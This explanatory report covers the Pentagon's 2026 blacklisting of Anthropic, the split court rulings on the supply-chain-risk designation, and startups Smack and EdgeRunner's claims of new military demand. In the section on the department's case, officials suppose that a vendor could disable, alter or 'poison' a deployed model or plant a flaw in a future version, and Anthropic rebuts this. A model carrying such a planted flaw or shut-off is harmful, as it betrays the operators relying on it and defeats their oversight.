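# The Pentagon's turn to AI startups after it blacklisted Anthropic

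## What happened, and the terms needed to follow it

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began removing its Claude models from military systems. On 9 April Reuters reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) that small companies building AI for the armed forces were suddenly hearing from generals, combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run US operations) and investors. Most of Reuters's examples came from two of those companies, Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI.

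Smack won its contract with the Marine Corps in March 2025, a year before the ban on Anthropic, and delivered a prototype in October 2025. The ban therefore did not win Smack the contract, though the Reuters story can leave that impression. Smack's chief executive told Reuters that in 2026, within weeks of the dispute becoming public, the Marines were calling meetings about how soon the prototype could go into regular use. Whether the ban caused that change of pace and whether the meetings led to anything are separate questions.

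### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Claude is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which usually run in large data centers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the ban, gives the best dated account of the military's use of Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company that already had approval for classified work. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic its own two-year agreement, under which the department could spend up to $200 million on work that Anthropic described as prototyping.

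Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI belonged to the same pilot program, but their models had not yet reached classified systems, according to Metz's *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. Claude had reached them with Palantir's help, so in early 2026 it was the only frontier model on the military's classified networks.

Anthropic's terms of use for its government models had ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare since at least March 2025, apparently without complaint from the Pentagon. The argument began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal that gives staff access to commercial AI models. Officials asked for an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic agreed to the clause with two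 exceptions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out both exceptions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). (The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War.) One exception was mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei noted that the government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and argued that AI could combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life before the law caught up. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. Amodei allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but held that current models were too unreliable to run them.

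The department replied that the law already prohibited the uses Anthropic feared, CBS News reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also insisted that the military, not a private company, should decide what its tools could safely be used for.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments like Defense to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor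 could do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement accepted any lawful purpose, but OpenAI said it was still free to build technical guardrails into its systems.

A supply-chain-risk designation is a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems, and from its contractors' work on those systems, on national-security grounds. No administration had applied one to an American company before. Sources give different dates for Anthropic's designation because it came in steps. Hegseth made the determination on 3 March, Anthropic received the letters on 4 March, and the Pentagon announced it on 5 March, as Toropin (2026) reported.

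The designation was also narrower than Hegseth's post. Contractors could not use Claude on work for the department but could still use it for other customers, according to the federal appeals court order that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That order left the designation in place for the time being. It came out on 8 April, the day before the Reuters story and two weeks after the California court had ruled the other way in the parallel case.

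A 6 March memo from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Contractors had the same time to stop using the products on defense work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical activities with no viable alternative. A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline from 2 September to 29 September, as Breaking Defense reported in *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). When Reuters published its report, military offices that relied on Claude had a little under six months to replace it.

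That deadline gives good reason to expect some new demand, but less reason to expect demand for startups, because the natural replacement for one frontier model is another, and OpenAI had signed within hours.

### Smack and EdgeRunner

Andrew Markoff and Clint Alanis, veterans of the Marine Corps' special operations command, founded Smack Technologies in 2024. In an interview for Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*, Markoff traced the idea to 2016, when he was a special operations officer for the task force fighting in Mosul and ran the targeting process on PowerPoint and whiteboards. When Alanis retired in 2023, he reported that little had changed.

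Smack Technologies announced $32 million in funding on 2 March 2026, the Monday after Hegseth's post, which was too soon for the ban to have prompted the investment. The company had 19 employees in April. By August it had 51, according to The Next Web's *Smack Technologies raises $61m as the Pentagon's hurry becomes a battlefield-AI business* (2026).

Smack's main product, Omega, does fires planning, which means deciding what to strike, with which weapons and sensors, and in what order. A second product, Alpha, is a forearm-worn display for keeping track of a fight. In August the company was still working toward its first ten to twenty Alpha prototypes. Smack trains its own models for this work instead of adapting a chatbot. Its customers in early 2026 were the Marine Corps, which used the software to plan months ahead; the Air Force, which used it to plan a few days ahead; and the Navy,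 which used it for decisions in the moment.

EdgeRunner, based in Seattle, was also founded in 2024, according to its investor Madrona. Its chief executive, Tyler Xuan Saltsman, is a former Army officer who handled logistics. He left after eight years and went on to work at Amazon Web Services and the image-generation company Stability AI. Co-founder Colton Malkerson ran enterprise sales at Stability. GeekWire reported in 2025 that the company had 21 employees.

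EdgeRunner sells AI assistants for specific military jobs, such as logistics and maintenance. It starts with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. It trains them further on military doctrine and compresses them into edge models, which are small enough to run on a laptop, phone or local server without a network connection.

EdgeRunner's selling point is that its models work without a connection to a data center. Frontier models need that connection, and an enemy can jam it or attack the data center. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* quotes Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, explaining that OpenAI's Pentagon contract covers only cloud access. Mulligan presented this limit as a safeguard because it keeps the models out of weapons and sensors. But it also excludes units that lack a reliable connection,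 and EdgeRunner was already trying to sell to those units before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic.

Neither EdgeRunner nor Smack makes a direct substitute for Claude. In March, the military was mainly using Claude to find patterns in large volumes of intelligence reports and summarize them, a source familiar with its use told CBS News. EdgeRunner's assistants come closer to doing this than Smack's strike planner does, though on a much smaller scale. A surge of interest in either firm must therefore reflect something other than a search for a direct replacement, perhaps a wish for more suppliers or impatience.

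### From prototype to regular use

Getting from a general's phone call to software running on a military network takes roughly four steps, which can overlap.

The first is a contract for a prototype, a trial version that the military buys for testing. This is often an Other Transaction agreement, or OTA. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* (2025) describes the prototype OTA as flexible but legally binding, and free of some of the rules governing traditional contracts. Anthropic's July 2025 award was a prototype OTA. Even getting a contract signed can be slow, and Saltsman told Reuters that EdgeRunner had waited more than a year for one with the Space Force.

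The next step is security approval. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assigns cloud services an impact level of 2, 4, 5 or 6, based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines these levels. Impact Level 5, or IL5, covers unclassified national security systems and sensitive unclassified data that needs more protection than level 4 gives. IL6 covers classified information up to Secret. Reuters wrote that IL6 also opens the way to top-secret data, but DISA stops at Secret and leaves anything higher to separate policies. The security vendor Armis reports that a later revision, from July 2025, reserves IL5 for national security systems.

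Moving from IL5 to IL6 is hard for a small firm. DISA requires the provider to dedicate its entire infrastructure to government use, connect through the military's separate Secret-level network, and already hold a federal contract. *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a DISA briefing (Rice, 2018), also lists cleared facilities and staff who are US citizens with Secret clearances. Most startups cannot build that themselves, but they can install their software on a cloud that has already been approved. The software then inherits the host's security compliance, though DISA still assesses the application separately. Companies such as Second Front, with which EdgeRunner signed a partnership in 2025, sell help with meeting these requirements. Saltsman said reaching IL6 normally takes 18 months or longer.

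DISA's approval covers one specific service, but nobody can use that service until an official on the customer's side signs an authority to operate (ATO), which is written permission to run the software on a given network. Before signing, the official must examine how the customer has set up the software and accept the remaining risk. Each application needs its own ATO, so a company that has satisfied an official at the Marines may face another at the Navy, even if much of the paperwork carries over. Software that runs entirely on a laptop falls outside DISA's cloud grades but still needs an ATO.

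Almost everyone who writes about the ATO complains about it. A first ATO takes six months to three years and sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system, according to a working-group report cited by FedTech (2025). Defense One's *Pentagon's innovation arm looks beyond acquisition reform to speed commercial tech buying* (2025) quotes Liz Young McNally of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, calling the process "a tremendous barrier". Carroll (2026), in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports the complaint that reviewers duplicate one another's work. Hunt (2025), who has experience with ATOs in several services, accepts the principle behind them but calls the practice an obstacle course in *The Pentagon's software approval process is broken. Here's how to fix it*.

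The Pentagon was trying to shorten security review well before it fell out with Anthropic. In April 2025 its acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, announced a fast track that would use AI tools to speed up approvals, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. So if a startup got through review unusually quickly in 2026, the ban may not be the reason.

The last step is production, when the military buys the product for regular use. Even after a successful prototype, this requires money in a budget, and budgets are set yearly. Smack stalled at this step. Its prototype worked, according to Reuters, but the funds for full production belonged to fiscal year 2027, and the company had no clear direction from the Marines through the winter.

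Federal fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. Reuters took it to start in October 2027, and so counted a move to field the software in 2026 as a gain of more than a year. Starting production in the summer of 2026 would have put Smack a few months ahead of the original schedule, unless the Marines had meant to buy late in that fiscal year.

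## What courts and officials put on record about the ban

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two statutes at once, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. By the autumn of 2026, it had won one case and lost the other. The loss kept Claude out of military work, so it matters more than the win to companies hoping to replace Anthropic.

### Two statutes, two courts

The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that a global supply chain had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from "covered systems", computer systems used for intelligence, command of forces, weapons and similar purposes. He may do so only to reduce the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. He must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure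 is reasonably available, and tell Congress what else he considered. Judge Rita Lin set out these limits in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She added that the statute gives the secretary no power over what other agencies buy or over contractors' work unrelated to covered systems.

The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines the risk similarly but refers to "any person" where § 3252 refers to "an adversary". A supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond, though the secretary can shorten the procedure for urgent national security reasons. To contest its exclusion, a supplier petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, rather than a trial court, and must do so within 60 days, as Hickey (2026) explained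 in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

Anthropic filed that petition on 9 March and sued in California the same day over the § 3252 designation. The California suit could cover more than the petition, so Anthropic also used it to challenge President Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's post telling military contractors to cut all ties.

### Why the department said it could not trust Anthropic

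The department made its written case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. The memo is dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behavior, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

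Michael said the danger grew as the negotiations went on. He said Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". It also took the dispute to the press, he said, and its leadership questioned how the department was using Claude during active military operations. Michael later gave the California court more detail on two of these claims. He based the claim about an approval role on a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The questioning was a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Before the ban, Amodei had confirmed to the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

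The phone call is probably the department's best point. Anthropic was offering a way around its own limits, but a commander who has to call a vendor in the middle of an operation has a real problem, even if no one intends sabotage. Thayer (2026) defended the department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and wrote the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit.

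Anthropic's reply was mostly technical. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, told the court that once the company hands a model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change by itself. An update is a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The two limits on use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

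The department offered no evidence against this account, and its argument shifted. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model but argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, which left distrust of the company as their only reason for treating it differently from its competitors.

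The concession also applies to the replacements. A model from OpenAI or a startup is opaque too, and its maker could plant a flaw in it. The department's security argument is therefore a reason to prefer suppliers whose intentions the department does not doubt, but not a technical reason to prefer one supplier's model to another's. A company that accepts any lawful use has an obvious advantage in earning that trust.

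### March and April: a split before the Reuters story

Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government's measures while the California case continued. She found the measures much broader than the stated worry about military systems. For example, according to her opinion, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, the National Endowment for the Arts could not use Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer-service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defense contractor.

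The injunction Anthropic won restored the situation that existed before the 27 February posts. It expressly left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI providers by lawful means and did not require the department to use Claude, so the ruling protected none of Anthropic's military business.

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the § 4713 designation until the court decided whether it was lawful. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. They acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. These included what counts as a supply-chain risk under § 4713 and what makes a case urgent enough for the shortened procedure.

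The judges also accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they considered the financial risk to one company a smaller concern than having courts supervise the military's choice of AI suppliers in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did speed up the case and set argument for May.

When Reuters published its story the next day, the Pentagon's ban was in force, but other agencies could still use Claude, according to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness", but the panel had not yet decided whether the designation was lawful. The ban gave officers a reason to call startups that month, but the court might lift it by the end of the year, which was a reason not to commit much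 money to them.

### August and September: opposite conclusions

On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She ruled by summary judgment, without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. She wrote that the record was "slim" and that Michael's memo was the government's entire rationale.

Lin's first ground was free speech. The government had to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly, and Lin found that it had not shown this. She noted in her August order that Anthropic's usage limits had been in place for two years, and that the department had cleared the company to support Top Secret work during that time. Officials raised a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public. Hegseth announced the designation the day after Amodei's public refusal, in a post that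 attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found that email hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

She also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Officials had not told the company the factual basis for the designation or let it respond, and the record contained no evidence of an emergency. If they had asked, Anthropic could have corrected their mistake about its access to deployed models.

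Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage, which does not include openly stating a contract term. In Lin's view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking awkward questions or bargaining stubbornly. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He told Congress that no less intrusive measure would work, but did not discuss any. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael.

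Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on § 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion, and Rao joined it. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk of the kind the statute covers, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. It held that Hegseth had exceeded no limit in the statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility.

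The two judges had signaled this at the May argument. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both suggested that this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, might be enough to support the designation. Unpredictability alone would rule out every supplier's model, so on this reasoning, as on Lin's, the case against Anthropic in particular depends on trust. Lin held that distrust could not support a designation without some sign of planned sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit left that judgment to the secretary.

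The statutes may explain some of the difference, since "any person" is easier to satisfy than "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

Henderson dissented. In May she had said, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Axios's *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she argued in her dissent that Anthropic did fall within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, but this is almost certainly an error for "did not", since the majority had ruled for the department.

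Both judgments can stand because they concern different legal acts. Lin's judgment removed the § 3252 designation and barred the agencies that had acted on Trump's order from carrying it out. The D.C. Circuit's left the § 4713 exclusion in effect, which alone is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work on them.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, criticized the September ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position. Startups that hope to benefit from the ruling could face the same power if they later refused a Pentagon demand, and they would have far less money than Anthropic to fight it.

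### Other suppliers in the court record

Officials gave the courts many reasons for dropping Anthropic but few for preferring other vendors. The closest statement on record about alternatives is from a meeting on 24 February, which Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described to the California court. The department did not dispute her account. By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

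At the time, the department had no other frontier model available on classified networks. Hegseth's actions that week were more consistent with this reliance on Claude than his words were. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act, under which the government could treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Three days later, in the post announcing the designation, he told the company to keep providing its services for up to six months. In its request for a stay, Anthropic argued that the department was contradicting itself by calling Claude too dangerous for contractors to use while requiring the company to keep supplying it.

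The reasons Lin quotes from Michael's memo are about control of the model and Anthropic's conduct, not dependence on a single supplier. That dependence is still a sensible reason to look for more suppliers, and it would explain interest in startups as well as in OpenAI.

The ban put pressure on companies that sold products built on Claude. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced terminated contracts and had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon business. She describes only one completed switch to a competitor, and it was in civilian work. An Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract moved a Food and Drug Administration job from Claude to another company's generative model, which she does not name. The rulings establish the department's stated reasons and what contractors could no longer do, but they contain no example of a military office replacing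 Claude with a startup's product.

### What a reversal would change

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the September decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The company warned that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

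It is unusual for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear a case, but there is a fair chance it will rehear Anthropic's. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had sided with the executive, and expects it to rehear this one. The court had not yet decided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

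If Anthropic won only on procedure, Claude might stay excluded. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Defense Department should have notified Hesai, a Chinese technology company, before labeling it a "Chinese military company". The court sent the label back to the department without canceling it. The same remedy here would let Hegseth repeat the process properly while the ban continued.

A win on the meaning of "supply-chain risk" would go further, because contractors could again build Claude into Pentagon work and Anthropic could again compete for it. But neither court can make the military buy Claude, and Lin said the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. In California, Anthropic did not challenge Hegseth's January order putting "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, so it would still have to accept that clause or get him to waive it. The department's deadline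 for removing Claude passed in September, so commanders should already have moved to something else by the time of any reversal.

A settlement could bring Claude back sooner than a judgment. In March, Michael thought a deal was close, and in April Amodei discussed working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, with senior White House officials. At about that time, the press reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to deploy Mythos. OpenAI and the other frontier companies would have the most to lose from a settlement because Claude would compete with them for the same work, whereas Smack and EdgeRunner do not sell a direct substitute for Claude.

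## What the startups' founders said in April 2026

The most detailed early account of how the ban affected startups is the Reuters story of 9 April. Mike Stone quoted three chief executives: Markoff of Smack, Saltsman of EdgeRunner, and Tyler Sweatt of Second Front, which helps other companies through security review. All three said military interest had jumped since the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. Smack and EdgeRunner also said that investors who had ignored them were now getting in touch.

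### Smack's Marine Corps contract

Markoff told Reuters that the Marines said little about the finished prototype over the winter, but that the spring meetings brought "very specific guidance and movement and energy" toward getting it ready for combat operations in 2026. He said U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM), the headquarters for the military's commando forces, also showed interest almost immediately.

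This sequence is believable, partly because it doesn't flatter Smack. A founder making up a success story would probably leave out the winter when his customer lost interest in a finished prototype. Markoff's account was also consistent in August, when he said that the Marine Corps and the Navy had both pressed Smack in the spring to speed up production, according to a second Reuters report, reprinted in The Star as *Pentagon pressure drives Smack's funding round* (2026). But both accounts come from Markoff, and neither report quotes a Marine.

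The claim about what the prototype can do is weaker. Reuters wrote that it cut a "months-long" planning process to roughly 15 minutes, but didn't say who had timed either one. By September Markoff was describing a smaller saving. He told Military Times (2026) that people sometimes take "like a month" to build the long-range plan, and one to four days to plan the next one to four days. "Months-long" may confuse how long the planning takes with how far ahead the plan extends, since Smack Technologies advertises plans that extend one to six months ahead. Going from a month to 15 minutes would still be a large saving, but it is the company's own estimate.

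### How much time the Marines could have saved

Reuters called fielding the prototype in 2026 "an acceleration of more than a year" because it dated the start of fiscal 2027 to October 2027. But fiscal 2028 starts that month, according to the U.S. Code's *Fiscal year* (2007).

So either the fiscal year or the month in the Reuters story is wrong. The month is the likelier mistake, because military budgets and schedules use fiscal years. Markoff or the Marines probably said "fiscal 2027", and the reporter apparently tried to convert it to a month and wrote "October 2027". If the Marines had instead budgeted the money for fiscal 2028, the month is right and the gain could have been more than a year.

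On that reading, the original plan allowed production to start at any time from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. Fielding the software in December 2026 would have been about nine months ahead of the latest start date, but not ahead of the earliest.

The first date was never very realistic, because Congress rarely passes a defense budget on time. It usually begins the year with a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that holds programs at the previous year's funding. The Pentagon has worked under one in 37 of the last 49 fiscal years, according to GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. These laws normally ban new defense production, as the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* explains. Most recently, parts of the department waited until 3 February 2026 for their full-year 2026 money, according to CSIS's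 *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, a budget analysis by a Washington think tank.

The same thing happened again in the autumn. In early September President Trump signed a stopgap spending bill that runs to 11 December. It bars the Pentagon from starting production of anything that lacked production funds in fiscal 2026 or earlier, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. At the end of November Congress still had no full-year budget. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026).

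These delays slightly increase the time that could be saved. Fielding Smack's software in July 2026 would have saved seven or eight months compared with waiting for a budget passed in February or March 2027, and fielding it in December would have saved two or three. This assumes that the stopgap's restrictions apply to Smack, which is uncertain because the Marines were already paying for the prototype.

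A bigger gap in Markoff's account is that he didn't say what money the Marines would use to buy the software sooner if the production money belonged to fiscal 2027. Urgent meetings with officers don't show that the officers had a budget. In late October, with fiscal 2027 already under way, Markoff still expected production "in the coming months", according to DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype to enhance joint military campaigning* (2026).

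A few months would still matter to a company with 19 employees. But bringing a purchase forward by a few months is a much smaller change of plan than doing so by more than a year, and a smaller cause could explain it.

### EdgeRunner's contract, meetings and security promise

Saltsman's main example was the long-delayed contract that the Space Force signed within weeks of the Anthropic dispute becoming public. "I can't prove that the Anthropic drama sped this up," he told Reuters, but he said he had "a sneaky suspicion it did".

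Saltsman was right to be careful, because a contract that had been in the queue for more than a year may have been close to signing anyway. Showing that the ban made a difference would require knowing how far the paperwork had got by late February, which the Space Force's contracting staff could say but Saltsman apparently couldn't. A few days earlier, he had offered a different explanation in the company's press release, *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*, where he said the award demonstrated EdgeRunner's "operational maturity". The release doesn't mention Anthropic. Both explanations are weak evidence, since companies routinely credit their own maturity in press releases and Reuters was asking about Anthropic.

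His account of the Navy is better evidence. He said that meetings that had been monthly or every two weeks were now happening several times a week, and he was in a position to know this and unlikely to be mistaken. The purpose of the meetings is less clear. EdgeRunner was seeking Navy approval to handle classified data that spring and received it in June, so many of the meetings may have been about security paperwork.

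That would also link the meetings to Saltsman's claim that the military had told EdgeRunner it could reach IL6 within three months instead of the usual 18 or more. Reuters didn't name the office that told EdgeRunner this. If it was the Navy, the extra meetings and the faster approval were one piece of good news that Reuters presented as two.

Saltsman, the founder who suspected that the ban had helped him, attributed the new timetable partly to the urgency created by the Anthropic dispute. He also cited pressure from Pentagon leaders to cut through procurement bureaucracy. They had already been pushing for faster security reviews for about a year.

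The approval was also narrower than Reuters made it sound, because IL6 doesn't cover top-secret data. EdgeRunner AI's June announcement of the approval, *U.S. Navy Awards EdgeRunner IL6 Authority to Operate*, mentioned only "SECRET-level data".

### Second Front and the wider market

Sweatt made the broadest claim, telling Reuters that Second Front had seen "a massive increase in demand from customers and the government" since the designation. His customers are other technology companies trying to get onto military networks, so he can see more of the market than Markoff or Saltsman can.

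But Sweatt gave no number, and he isn't fully independent of the other two. EdgeRunner has been a Second Front partner since 2025, so its rush to get approved may be part of the increase he noticed. His business would also pick up if software companies merely hoped the ban would bring them Pentagon work. Sweatt said the Pentagon was turning to his customers, but he would mostly have heard that from them.

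Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran whose firm AIN Ventures backs defense startups, had said something similar in March. He told Defense One that he was seeing "strong pull signals from military customers", particularly from SOCOM and Indo-Pacific Command, which is responsible for any war with China. This fits what Markoff said about SOCOM, which signed a prototype agreement with Smack in October. However, Indo-Pacific Command's headquarters had been using AI extensively for more than a year by then, so at least some of this interest predated the ban.

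### What the founders could know

All the people Reuters named sell to the Pentagon and gain from looking popular. A general who reads that the Marines are in a hurry to get Smack's software may ask for a demonstration, and an investor may worry about missing out. Reuters was also writing about startups that had benefited from the ban, so it would have left out a startup that had heard nothing from the Pentagon since February.

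The interviews are still useful evidence despite these problems. Founders know when the calls started, which commands made them and what the callers wanted. Contract databases don't record any of this, and meetings can increase months before anyone signs a contract. Smack and EdgeRunner very probably got more attention in March 2026 than in January, and their founders are good witnesses to that change.

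The founders are much less able to explain why officers called. An officer who wants a demonstration might be replacing Claude, following an order to find more suppliers, or preparing for a war. Neither founder quoted an officer who cited the ban as the reason for calling. In August, Markoff described a broader worry inside the Pentagon that troops in a war against a major power would lose contact with headquarters and need tools that work without it. The military had that worry before it fell out with Anthropic.

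In the April story, an unnamed Pentagon official said the department would "continue to rapidly deploy frontier AI capabilities to the warfighter through strong industry partnerships". The official could have said the same in January, and the statement describes OpenAI at least as well as Smack, so it is weak evidence of a turn to startups.

Better evidence of the department's motive comes from inside it. A Pentagon technologist, also unnamed, had earlier told Reuters that the department realized how heavily it depended on one AI provider, and that the falling-out forced it to find more. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo against Anthropic, said much the same publicly in early March. He said Pentagon leaders had learned that Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He called it "a whoa moment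 for the whole leadership" because they realized they might have no alternative if Anthropic cut them off.

Michael was defending the ban when he said this, so he had reason to stress the danger. Still, neither he nor the technologist was selling anything, and their accounts together make it likely that the department wanted more suppliers. They don't show that it wanted startups in particular. If Michael's account is right, the department's fear of depending on one company began with the raid, weeks before the ban. That fear may have led to both the ban and the calls to startups, and some of the calls might have come even if Anthropic had signed.

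## What contracts, security approvals and funding show

Calls from generals help a startup only if they lead to money or permission to run software on military networks. Smack and EdgeRunner got some of both in 2026, but neither announced a production order, and Smack raised far more from investors than it disclosed in military contracts.

The table lists the main announcements. Almost all the details come from the companies rather than the buyers. Markoff gave DefenseScoop the value of the October agreement, and the July entry is based on what Smack told Reuters for Stone's August story.

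| Announced in 2026 | Company | Buyer or investor | Amount | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Smack | Investors led by Geodesic Capital and Costanoa Ventures | $32 million | Seed and Series A funding | Smack Technologies |
| 6 April | EdgeRunner | Space Force, Space Systems Command | Undisclosed | Six-month fixed-price contract | EdgeRunner AI |
| 1 June | EdgeRunner | Navy | None (not a purchase) | IL6 authority to operate | EdgeRunner AI |
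| July | Smack | Joint Fires Network; Marine Corps Warfighting Lab | "More than seven figures" together | Prototype contracts | Stone |
| 17 August | Smack | Investors led by Costanoa Ventures and First In | $61 million | Series B funding | Stone |
| 26 October | Smack | Special Operations Command | Up to $7.5 million | Prototype OTA | DefenseScoop |

### Smack's old contracts and returning investors

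Smack announced its first $32 million a day before Hegseth signed the formal designation. The total combined a new Series A with an earlier seed round.

The contracts Smack announced in July may not be evidence of a change, even though the announcement came after the spring meetings that Markoff described. Smack had named both customers in its press release of 2 March, as examples of contracts it had "already secured". Stone wrote only that Smack announced the contracts in July, but The Next Web wrote that Smack won them that month and that the military's courtship of the company had "since hardened into contracts".

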